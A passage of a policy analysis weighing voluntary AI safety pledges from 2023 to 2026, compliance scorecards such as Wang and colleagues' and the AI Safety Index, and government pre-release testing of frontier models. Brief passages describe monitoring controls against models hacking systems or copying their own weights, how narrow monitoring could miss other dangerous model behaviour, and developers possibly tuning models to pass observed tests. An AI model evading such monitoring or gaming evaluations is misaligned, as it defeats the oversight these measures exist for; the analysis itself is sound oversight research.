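In the commitment on model weights, companies promise a programme against insider threats that is "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property". This standard is unusual because it depends on the company's own practices, so a company that protects all its secrets badly can comply by protecting its weights badly too. Fist thought that companies obviously had a financial reason to protect the weights, because training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars. His colleague Bill Drexel was less confident, and warned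 that newer developers might not fully recognise the threat of Chinese theft. Both could be right, since the same promise may restate what a large firm already does and require a young one to change.

The wording alone gives clearer evidence about companies that publish their weights on purpose, since the security commitment does not stop them from doing so. In its announcement, the White House summarised the promise as releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, called that line "a gaping hole", since anyone who obtains the weights can modify the model to remove its safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 only days earlier, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Ee and O'Brien, of the research organisation GovAI, also noted that the commitments give no guidance on when a company should publish its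 weights. They found this unsurprising because the signatories' own policies differed so much.

The commitments also don't fully specify what a company must do after a test. The preamble describes a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight commitments makes a release depend on the results of red-teaming. Ee and O'Brien asked whether senior executives would have to see the results before approving a release, and whether outside experts would get to test the final version or only an earlier one. On a literal reading, a company could find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. The maximum cost of the red-teaming commitment is therefore low, because it doesn't require a company to delay a release and lose sales, which can be far more expensive than the tests.

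### How readers judged the commitments in 2023

Another reason many early critics thought the commitments shallow was that the companies already did much of what they promised. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already practiced red-teaming. Seamans wrote in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* that all seven companies "surely" tested their products before release, and that only the use of outside testers was new. Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines* dismissed the agreement as closer to public relations than to meaningful action, partly because the companies had already done much of it.

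These are judgements about the baseline, so the critics could not have got them from the text. They are also less certain than they sound. Seamans was inferring what sensible companies do, and WilmerHale did not name the companies that tested their models or compare their tests with the list in the commitment. A company that checks a chatbot for insults and racial bias can truthfully say that it red-teams, but it would need new staff to test for radiological weapons.

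Seamans's remark about outside testers shows how easily a reader can err in the other direction. The requirement for independent experts was not new, at least for OpenAI. Its technical report on GPT-4, published four months before the White House announcement, described tests by more than fifty outside experts. From the wording alone, a reader could take this requirement to be the demanding part of the commitment, because a company has obvious reasons to keep strangers away from an unreleased product. Seamans also asked how long the tests would take and what the testers would count as unsafe, and the answers could still have made a difference.

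Some of the companies already published certain information about their models and withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. In *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, the law firm Slaughter and May asked whether the commitments would force these companies to release more than they would be happy to. The wording of the promise to publish reports doesn't settle this because, as WilmerHale noted, it does not specify how detailed the reports must be.

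Other critics focused on enforcement. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) gave the companies some credit for reasonably detailed statements of intent but wanted target dates, independent audits and consequences for failure. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove they had done enough, especially on security, where doing something on paper is very different from reducing the risk. Tech Brew (2023) reported that neither the linguist Emily Bender nor the technology policy scholar Brandie Nonnecke expected much from the commitments. Bender suspected that the White House, facing a divided Congress, wanted to appear to be doing something.

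Weak enforcement makes a promise easier to break, but not shallower. A company could sign a very demanding text that nobody enforces, like the invented pause pledge above. So the critics who complained about missing audits were making a different point from those who complained that the companies had promised to carry on as usual, though both groups expected little to change.

Some readers were more hopeful. Fist thought the agreement was meaningful because its seven signatories included most of the companies able to build the most advanced systems. Ee and O'Brien saw a possible benefit to the companies. Competition law can make rivals nervous about sharing information, and the White House's endorsement might reassure them that they could cooperate on safety. If so, the information-sharing commitment could have made cooperation easier for companies that already wanted it, a benefit that a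 reader looking only for burdens in the text would miss.

### What the 2026 accord requires

The accord of 29 September 2026 is shorter than the 2023 commitments, but in some ways it covers more. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it applies to every company "training and deploying frontier models". It sets no threshold that a model must meet to be covered, although it doesn't define "frontier" either. The first layer of control operates "during training and deployment", so it can apply to a model that the company never releases. In 2023 the companies promised red-teaming only for major public releases.

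Internal monitoring, the first of the four layers described above, covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reports that the companies promise to implement controls that will "ensure" no model of theirs hacks into a computer system or gains access to one in a way nobody intended. This sounds extremely demanding because it can be read as a guarantee, which a company would break whenever one of its models got into a system it should have stayed out of, however careful the company was. But the main verb is "implement", and its object is the controls. On that reading, "ensure" only states what the controls are for, and a company that installs reasonable controls has kept its promise even if they fail. The two readings have very different nominal costs, and no agreed body decides which one applies.

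The auditor assesses only whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company sets its monitoring to raise an alarm only when a model tries to copy its own weights. An auditor could confirm that the alarm works perfectly, even though the model could do many other dangerous things without triggering it. As with the 2023 commitment on model weights, the company's own choices determine the standard it has to meet.

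The accord also leaves most practical questions about audits open. The National Law Review observes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how to test or what to report, and that the government has no role in choosing auditors. Nor does the accord prescribe what the board committee must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem. The companies promise to remedy "any issues", but they set no deadline and don't promise to keep a model off the market in the meantime. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The signatories themselves will therefore supply many of the missing terms.

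They began to do so at the meeting of 3 December described above, where they accepted a year-end deadline for the internal team and the auditor. The deadline makes those two promises easier to check. In September a company without an auditor could say it was still looking, but that will not be an adequate answer in January. The deadline does little to establish the baseline, though, because it doesn't show which companies already had an auditor.

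The signatories give a hint about the baseline when they declare that the controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and that they are committed to them "regardless of whether this is required". If they meant this, they might well have introduced similar controls without the accord, and its depth would be small. Its depth could be greater if they wrote it to please the White House. The National Law Review points out that banks and other regulated businesses routinely combine management controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. That makes it plausible that a large company would adopt the scheme on its own, but it doesn't establish that any of the six would have.

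Commentators disagreed less about the contents of the accord than about whether to welcome it, which can depend on whether one supports self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also described the accord as a path towards self-regulation, but called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that it should give people more confidence in the technology.

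### Auditors on the rules for auditors

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, and the two agree on a narrow scope. The firm issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm had also helped to design the controls, its objectivity would be in doubt.

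Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. These rules could improve audits and also bring business to firms that already hold the credentials. Another auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose summary states openly that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

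Their interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedies they propose, but it hardly affects their description of the gap. Any reader can confirm that the accord does not define independence, and the National Law Review lists the same omissions. Desai also concedes that smaller developers could be shut out if assessments become too expensive, a point that does not obviously help her firm.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

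The National Law Review writes that companies face no legal consequence for breaking a voluntary commitment. That is true of the accord itself, but a company that breaks a public promise may still face a deceptive practices claim under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, described above.

As soon as the White House announced the 2023 commitments, lawyers pointed out that a company could face legal action for breaking them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already treated some broken public promises as violations and had warned that it would watch what generative AI companies said in public. Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* that the commitments exposed the companies to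 such action because senior people from each company had publicly affirmed them at the White House. If a company's conduct showed its statement was false or misleading to consumers, the FTC could bring a case, and the states could do so under almost identical laws of their own.

This possibility pleased some observers and alarmed others. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* welcomed the commitments partly because they supported the FTC's authority, and suggested they might be the strongest step available in a country where AI legislation often stalls. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, were astonished by a *Washington Post* report in which an unnamed FTC official said departures from the commitments might count as deceptive. They called the companies' participation "not-so-voluntary".

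The most important of the route's several limits is the wording. Kelley Drye concedes that many of the 2023 principles are vague or concern future actions, but cites the promise of internal and external testing as one the FTC could act on at once. The *Post* pointed out that the companies had accepted no specific deadlines or reporting requirements, which would complicate enforcement. A company accused of failing to "prioritize" research could list its research projects, and it would be hard to prove that there were too few.

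A deception case also requires a misleading statement that matters to consumers, and a company might argue that hardly anyone chose its chatbot because of a promise made at the White House. For a first violation, the FTC can generally obtain an order but not a fine, though it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. The president who signed the accord also appoints the FTC's leaders, who may be reluctant to sue companies over an agreement he has celebrated.

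Detection may be the hardest part. Companies need not publish their audits, so the chance that outsiders catch a breach (q in the calculation above) is low for most of the accord's terms. Hiring an auditor is an exception, because the FTC could ask for the auditor's name and contract. The December deadline also removes some of the vagueness that the *Post* identified in 2023. The parties could still dispute whether the auditor was independent. A company would run a clearer risk if it advertised an independent audit by a firm that had helped build the controls.

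The companies' lawyers can weigh these risks when they help draft a pledge. Details such as a date or a defined standard make a pledge more demanding but also easier to enforce. A company that fears a deception case therefore has a reason to prefer vague wording even if it intends to behave well. Vague wording limits how much the text can require, but it is only weak evidence that a company plans to do as little as possible.

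### Where a reading of the text can go wrong

The range at the start of this section assumes that the least costly way to comply stays the same, but it can change. On the fixed-date reading of the July 2023 scope clause, no model on the market was in scope when the companies signed, but within a few years most of the signatories' important new models were. The scope was narrow for the models of 2023, but that did not mean the commitment would stay inexpensive. The clause was public, but nobody could know then how many future models it would cover.

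Words such as "independent" and "robust" can also be defined more strictly later. If the signatories, a court or an insurer adopted a strict definition of an independent auditor, a company could no longer comply by hiring a friendly consultant. The nominal cost at signing would have been low only because readers assumed the weakest interpretation. The Bletchley statement of 2023 had even weaker wording about government tests, and companies later let governments test their models.

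Some texts also offer fairly good evidence of depth, because they require something that hardly any company would do for its own reasons. The best candidate is the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's threshold. A company that has spent heavily on a finished model rarely leaves it unused, so if a model exceeded the threshold, keeping the promise would probably require a real sacrifice. This conclusion rests on general knowledge of how businesses behave, and it could be wrong, since fear of lawsuits might keep the same model off the market without any promise. Still, it is much safer than any guess about how much red-teaming Google would have done without a promise.

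A reader can judge a commitment's shallowness most reliably when its wording makes an exclusion unambiguous. The 2023 promise to mark generated content applies to "audio or visual content". Progress in AI won't bring written text within that phrase, and no regulator could plausibly read it to include text, so a company that leaves its chatbot's written answers unmarked has not broken this promise. A reader can be less sure about an exclusion that depends on the word "current".

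## What compliance scores measure

A reader can use a pledge's text to put an upper limit on its cost, but not to tell whether the company kept the pledge. Several groups have therefore graded companies on their conduct. Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the most detailed attempt for the 2023 White House commitments.

### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the text. They scored all sixteen signatories on every indicator, producing 480 scores. A company earned a point if the researchers found one of its own public documents showing that it had done what the passage describes. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis, and they stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

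OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent, but it had only signed in July 2024 and had about five months to produce evidence. The mean was 53.3 per cent.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
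| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The overall mean gives every indicator the same weight, so public reports count for much more than the reporting of flaws. If each commitment counts equally instead, the mean falls to 49 per cent and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

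Some of the figures differ between versions and even within one version. The mean score is 53 per cent in the preprint's abstract and 52 in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025. Both abstracts put the average for model-weight security at 17 per cent, but the preprint's results section puts it at 22.9. The difference is entirely due to Palantir's score. The preprint's text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored nothing on security, but the chart of individual scores gives it all three points. Without those points, the average falls from 22.9 per cent to 16.7. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the text also names Anthropic as the only company with a programme against insider threats. However, the overall mean of 53.3 per cent includes Palantir's three points.

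Two researchers each scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, and some of it to differences in how much detail companies publish. The whole team then discussed each disputed score until it agreed. A single indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, the entire gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so small differences in rank mean little.

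### What a point says about cost

All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues remark that market forces reward this, since a company has to tell customers what a model is good for in order to sell it. Adobe earned its point with a press release. Only five companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, which do less to attract customers. All sixteen also earned the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

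The average for marking content is high partly because half of the signatories made no models that generate audio or images and received the points by default. The other eight averaged 83.9 per cent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Four of Anthropic's 24 points come from this rule. Without those four indicators, its score would be 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. The rule is defensible as a measure of compliance, because a company with no image generator can't break a promise to mark its images. But the points given by default are not evidence of what marking content costs, since those companies had nothing to mark.

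A company could also earn points for things it had done before it signed. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. Adobe earned one point for forming the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that promotes transparency about the origin of digital content. It had started the coalition in 2019, four years before it signed the White House commitments. That work was part of Adobe's baseline, but it still counts as compliance.

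The indicators that few companies met are not necessarily the expensive ones. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met "information sharing with government", through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, though new testing agreements in 2026 have made that result out of date. Giving early access to a model can certainly be costly. But no company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI, and a modest public information campaign would surely cost less than weeks of government testing. A low pass rate can also have causes outside the company. The US institute did not exist when the first fifteen companies signed, so they could not have planned to share anything with it.

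Yes-or-no indicators also don't show how much a company did. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (July 2024), the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but these excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All three still earned Wang and colleagues' point for including AI systems in such a programme. A programme that also covered jailbreaks could cost far more but would earn the same point.

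Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI had failed to meet the commitment to reward reports of flaws, because its programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points for the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened its programme before the end of the year, or he and Wang's team may have interpreted the commitment differently.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. Adobe has its own red team test Firefly, its image generator, but it received no point for this because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reports obliges companies to publish what they do. They still think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the companies made their promises so publicly.

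### Why early signers scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 per cent on average, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that signing weeks earlier explains the gap, because both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. They suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

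If Wang and colleagues are right, much of the difference in scores reflects what the companies were already doing before they signed. The higher-scoring group may have changed less because of the pledge than the lower-scoring group, since it had less left to do. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not test it in the obvious way, by scoring the companies as they were before signing.

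Membership of the Frontier Model Forum complicates the comparison. The forum's six members averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 for the other ten companies, and all six had signed in July. Inflection, the only early signer outside the forum, scored 36.7 per cent, which is below the September average. Signing early therefore doesn't seem to have raised scores much by itself, though one company is too few to be sure. The forum's members also include some of the largest AI developers, which have more staff to run tests and write reports regardless of what they have promised.

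### A perfect score at no cost

Suppose a scorecard has four yes-or-no indicators, and a company must spend 40 units to meet each one. Three invented companies sign the pledge.

| Company (invented) | Indicators it would have met anyway | Indicators it meets after signing | Indicators it can document publicly | Score | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| Birch | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 80 |
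| Cedar | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 160 |

Alder already did everything on the list and would have continued without the pledge. Birch had no safety staff and hired a team because it had signed, but it completed only half the list. Cedar did everything it promised but kept all of it confidential. The company with the best score gave up nothing, while the one with the worst score gave up the most. Real companies may not follow this pattern, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone.

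In the earlier equation for effective cost, a compliance score helps to estimate only what a company saved by falling short of the commitment's text. Even a perfectly accurate score does not show what the company would have spent anyway, so without that baseline it cannot measure depth.

Researchers could roughly estimate the baseline if they had June 2023 scores for the same companies and for similar companies that never signed, because they could then compare how much each group changed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. Even a comparison over time would be imperfect, because companies that choose to sign a pledge probably differ from those that don't. The scores also count indicators rather than spending, so a cheap new web page and an expensive new testing team would look like equal changes.

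A reliable zero would be more informative about cost than a perfect score is. A company that did nothing about a commitment gave up nothing for it, apart from any penalty or failed attempt. Most zeros in the White House study are not reliable, because the company may have acted without telling anyone. The exception is a zero on a promise to publish something, since a company that publishes nothing has clearly not kept that promise.

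### Scorecards for the Seoul commitments

The central promise at Seoul in 2024 was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai) as signatories that had not published one. Unless they paid for drafts they never published, they have spent nothing on this promise, though breaking it has brought them some bad publicity.

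For the companies that did publish safety policies, the publication dates show better than the grades what they were already doing before the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, records that several companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul summit* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies that already had them. The promise to publish therefore required little change from these companies when they signed it.

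The promise probably had more effect on companies without a framework. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, by the creator of a tracker of the Seoul promises, notes that some policies appeared in the week of the deadline. The deadline very likely had some influence on this. But the pledge doesn't explain the whole increase, because European and American lawmakers were also moving towards requiring such documents, so some companies would have needed to write one soon anyway.

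Counting documents has its own problems. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, so IBM's document comes close to describing its baseline. The tracker's creator asked whether a company really fulfils its commitment with a policy it may abandon if its rivals behave worse. His watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), concluded just after the deadline that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the promise.

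*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores what companies' written frameworks contain, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework without spending more on safety. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve published frameworks would get only a little over half of the available points, about three times the median score. The paper also finds the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

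### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades a much wider range of conduct. For its 2026 index, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, though not every expert graded every subject. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

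On some indicators, companies can get credit for actions unrelated to keeping promises, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The experts also judge companies by absolute standards, so a practice gets the same credit whether a company adopted it because of a pledge, a law or its own plans.

The institute uses the word "baseline" for a list of obligations under a European code of practice and several American state laws, which it gave its experts as background for their grades. The list could also help someone estimate a pledge's baseline in the sense used here, which is what the company would have done without the pledge. California's law, for example, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A voluntary promise to report the same incidents to the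 same officials would now have no depth in California. The index does not estimate this kind of baseline, and neither do the trackers of the Seoul commitments or Wang and colleagues.

The index allows one crude comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. Mistral and Z.ai signed, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't, and none of the four has published a safety framework. On safety frameworks, each pair received one D- (Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) and one failing grade (Mistral and DeepSeek). Four companies are far too few for a general conclusion, but the comparison gives no sign that signing changed anything at Mistral or Z.ai.

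Readers can also follow companies over time, because the institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions, which could mean that it behaved worse, disclosed less or met stricter reviewers. It did not answer the institute's survey this time, so less disclosure may be part of the explanation. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. For example, its finding that Anthropic has substantially implemented its framework relies on Anthropic's own survey response.

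### The case for keeping score

Scorecards can do some good even if they don't measure cost. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure by making companies' practices visible and comparable. A company can easily overlook a commitment that nobody checks, but a public score of zero is harder to ignore when a rival has earned a point. Wang and colleagues found at least one company that met each of their three indicators for protecting model weights, and they argue that the silent companies could therefore probably disclose more without making theft easier.

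A scorecard may also increase the expected penalty for breaking a promise. The insincere company in the earlier calculation signed because outsiders would catch only one breach in ten. If a scorecard raised the chance to three in ten, the expected penalty would rise from 10 to 30. That is more than the company gained from its promise, so it would no longer benefit from signing. Press coverage could increase the penalty as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the latest index and named four companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

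Most of the evidence that this works comes from an older scorecard. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an index by Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This is good evidence that campaigners can use a scorecard, but weaker evidence that a scorecard makes companies spend more.

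A company can also improve a bad score with little effort. If it already restricts access to its model weights, it can gain a point by describing the restrictions on its website. This informs the public but doesn't change how the company protects the weights. A rising average could therefore reflect better documentation as easily as better conduct.

Companies could make scorecards more useful by publishing the date when each practice began, so that researchers could separate the practices that came before a pledge from those that followed it. They could add these dates to pages like the one Wang and colleagues praise, where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Outsiders could check many of the dates against old documents. It would be much harder to check what a company had been planning to do before the pledge, and a company that wanted credit for its pledge would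 have a reason to understate those plans.

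## Government access before release

A scorecard measures conduct at one date, so it may not show that a promise is becoming more burdensome to keep. The promise to let governments test AI models before release has existed long enough to track from year to year. It began as a phrase in a prime minister's speech, and by 2026 five large developers had agreements with an American testing agency.

### "Early or priority access"

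In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got each of them to agree to give his government access to their latest models before release, so that a new task force could test the models for dangers. On 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak announced that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

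The companies had negotiated this wording with the government, but the two sides had not worked out the technical details. Because of the word "or", a company could keep the promise by giving officials a model a month before launch or, on a literal reading, by putting them at the front of the queue on launch day. "Access" could mean a copy of the model's weights on a secure government computer, or a connection to a model that stayed on the company's own machines. A company could therefore satisfy the promise by doing as little as opening a few accounts or as much as handing over the weights, its most valuable secret.

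British officials first read the commitment in its more demanding sense and asked for the models' weights. The companies considered this unacceptable, since giving one government access would invite requests from many others. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and decided that they needed the companies' goodwill more than the weights. They dropped the request and, TIME reports, privately conceded that they should never have made it.

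Testing on the companies' computers also let employees watch the tests, and some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. A tester could, for example, ask about a harmless virus that called for the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one.

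The two sides therefore bargained to settle what the promise meant after Sunak had announced it. The companies had the stronger position because no law obliged them to provide anything. Their position and the cost of the promise could both change. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

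### What the companies promised at Bletchley

The announcement at Bletchley Park in November 2023 involved more companies, and it is much less clear what they agreed to. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

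The session statement that the UK government published the same day contains no such agreement. Its sentence on tests before deployment is in a paragraph on governments' responsibilities, and at the end the participants express only a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice.

The company heads were no more specific. In that day's UK government press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute, Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to "working with" it, and Nick Clegg of Meta offered help with benchmarks. None of them mentioned giving the institute a model before release. Six months later, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* described the outcome in similarly general terms.

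| Text | Wording | Does it promise access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, June 2023 | "early or priority access" | Arguably, for three companies |
| Sunak, November 2023 | "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" | Yes, if he described the agreement accurately |
| Session statement, November 2023 | "collaborate on testing the next generation" | No |
| Company heads, November 2023 | "look forward to partnering closely" and similar | No |
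| UK AISI, May 2024 | "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations" | It does not mention timing |

Observers have since disagreed about whether the companies broke a promise. Those who think they did point out that a prime minister announced the agreement publicly at an event the company heads attended, and that the companies did not publicly correct him. Those who doubt it reply that nobody has produced a text in which the companies agreed to submit their models, and that Sunak had an obvious reason to make his summit sound successful. Even on the day, Perrigo called the announcement "light on details" in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) and noted that Sunak had not explained how it differed from the one in June.

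The companies' silence is weak evidence of a promise, because a company negotiating with the British government would hardly want to contradict the prime minister. But the silence also let the companies gain some of the credit for a promise without signing anything. Critics reasonably argue that a company should correct officials who it knows are relying on a promise it never made.

The evidence is also stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had negotiated the June wording, and TIME describes what their chief executives agreed to in May as access before release, so these three had probably promised something of the kind. For Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and the others who joined at Bletchley, Sunak's speech is almost the only evidence. If OpenAI and Meta had both released a model without showing it to the institute, only OpenAI would clearly have fallen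 short of something it had agreed to, and it could still have cited the word "or" in the June wording in its defence.

### Who had given access by April 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let the British institute test them. Anthropic had also released its latest models in March without giving the institute early access. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, added in its newsletter summary of the report that only Google DeepMind had provided a model before deployment. Three people later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, and two of them said it had found no significant risks beyond those already known.

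The companies that had not given access gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that his company was working with the institute on how to do it. Clegg objected to the number of governments involved. He said companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

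Clark's explanation fits the managerial school's view that many breaches come from a lack of capacity. Anthropic's later conduct supports the explanation, since the company let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, about two months after Clark's remark.

Clegg had a reasonable point about the burden, since a developer that submits a model to ten agencies may have to answer ten sets of questions and wait for the slowest agency. But governments had said at Bletchley that they planned to share their results, which would reduce the repetition. He preferred the American institute, but that did not quickly lead to a test there either. The institute signed early-access agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, not Meta.

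For the first ten months, the promise required little more from most companies than time spent negotiating. Shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the UK AI Safety Institute's approach did not provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. Anyone judging the promise at that point could reasonably have concluded that it had changed nothing.

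### From a few tests to standing agreements

By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before public launch (Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1). Most of its testing may therefore have been on models already available to the public, which burdens a developer far less than testing before release.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their new models before release. These agreements earned both companies their point for sharing information with government in the White House scorecard. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI renegotiated the two agreements and, on 5 May 2026, added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models whose developers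 had reduced the safeguards for testing.

Britain also reached further agreements, and CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently shared frontier models with the British institute before deployment. But Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. Meta is neither on CEPA's list nor among the five companies with CAISI agreements in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

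The figure of 40 evaluations shows that the cost recurs, but not how large it is. An agency may evaluate one model several times, and a two-day automated test counts the same as a month of work by specialists.

It is also hard to say how much of this access resulted from the 2023 promise. The promise had the same wording in April 2024, when most of the companies were giving no access. In the meantime, the British institute had hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and, according to TIME, won the industry's respect. Models had also become more capable, which gave developers their own reason to want expert testers. Some of them might have offered access by 2026 even if Sunak had never asked. But the early promise gave Britain a reason to build a testing team before it had many models to test, and companies might have been slower to give access to a team with no experience. The American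 agreements are also new promises with their own terms, so it would be a mistake to attribute their whole cost to a phrase in a British speech.

### What a test requires of a developer

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes what the institute needs for a good test. The institute had begun to divide its work into three tiers, though it said the tiers were still being developed.

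| Tier | Main methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Manual attempts to bring out a model's abilities, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes experiments on how much a model helps people with a harmful task | Several weeks |

A surprising or worrying result in one tier of testing leads to the next, so the length of a test depends on what the testers find. A developer whose models are becoming more dangerous can therefore expect longer tests under the same agreement. In 2023 a company could sincerely have expected a few days of automated questions, because testers had less to follow up in that year's models.

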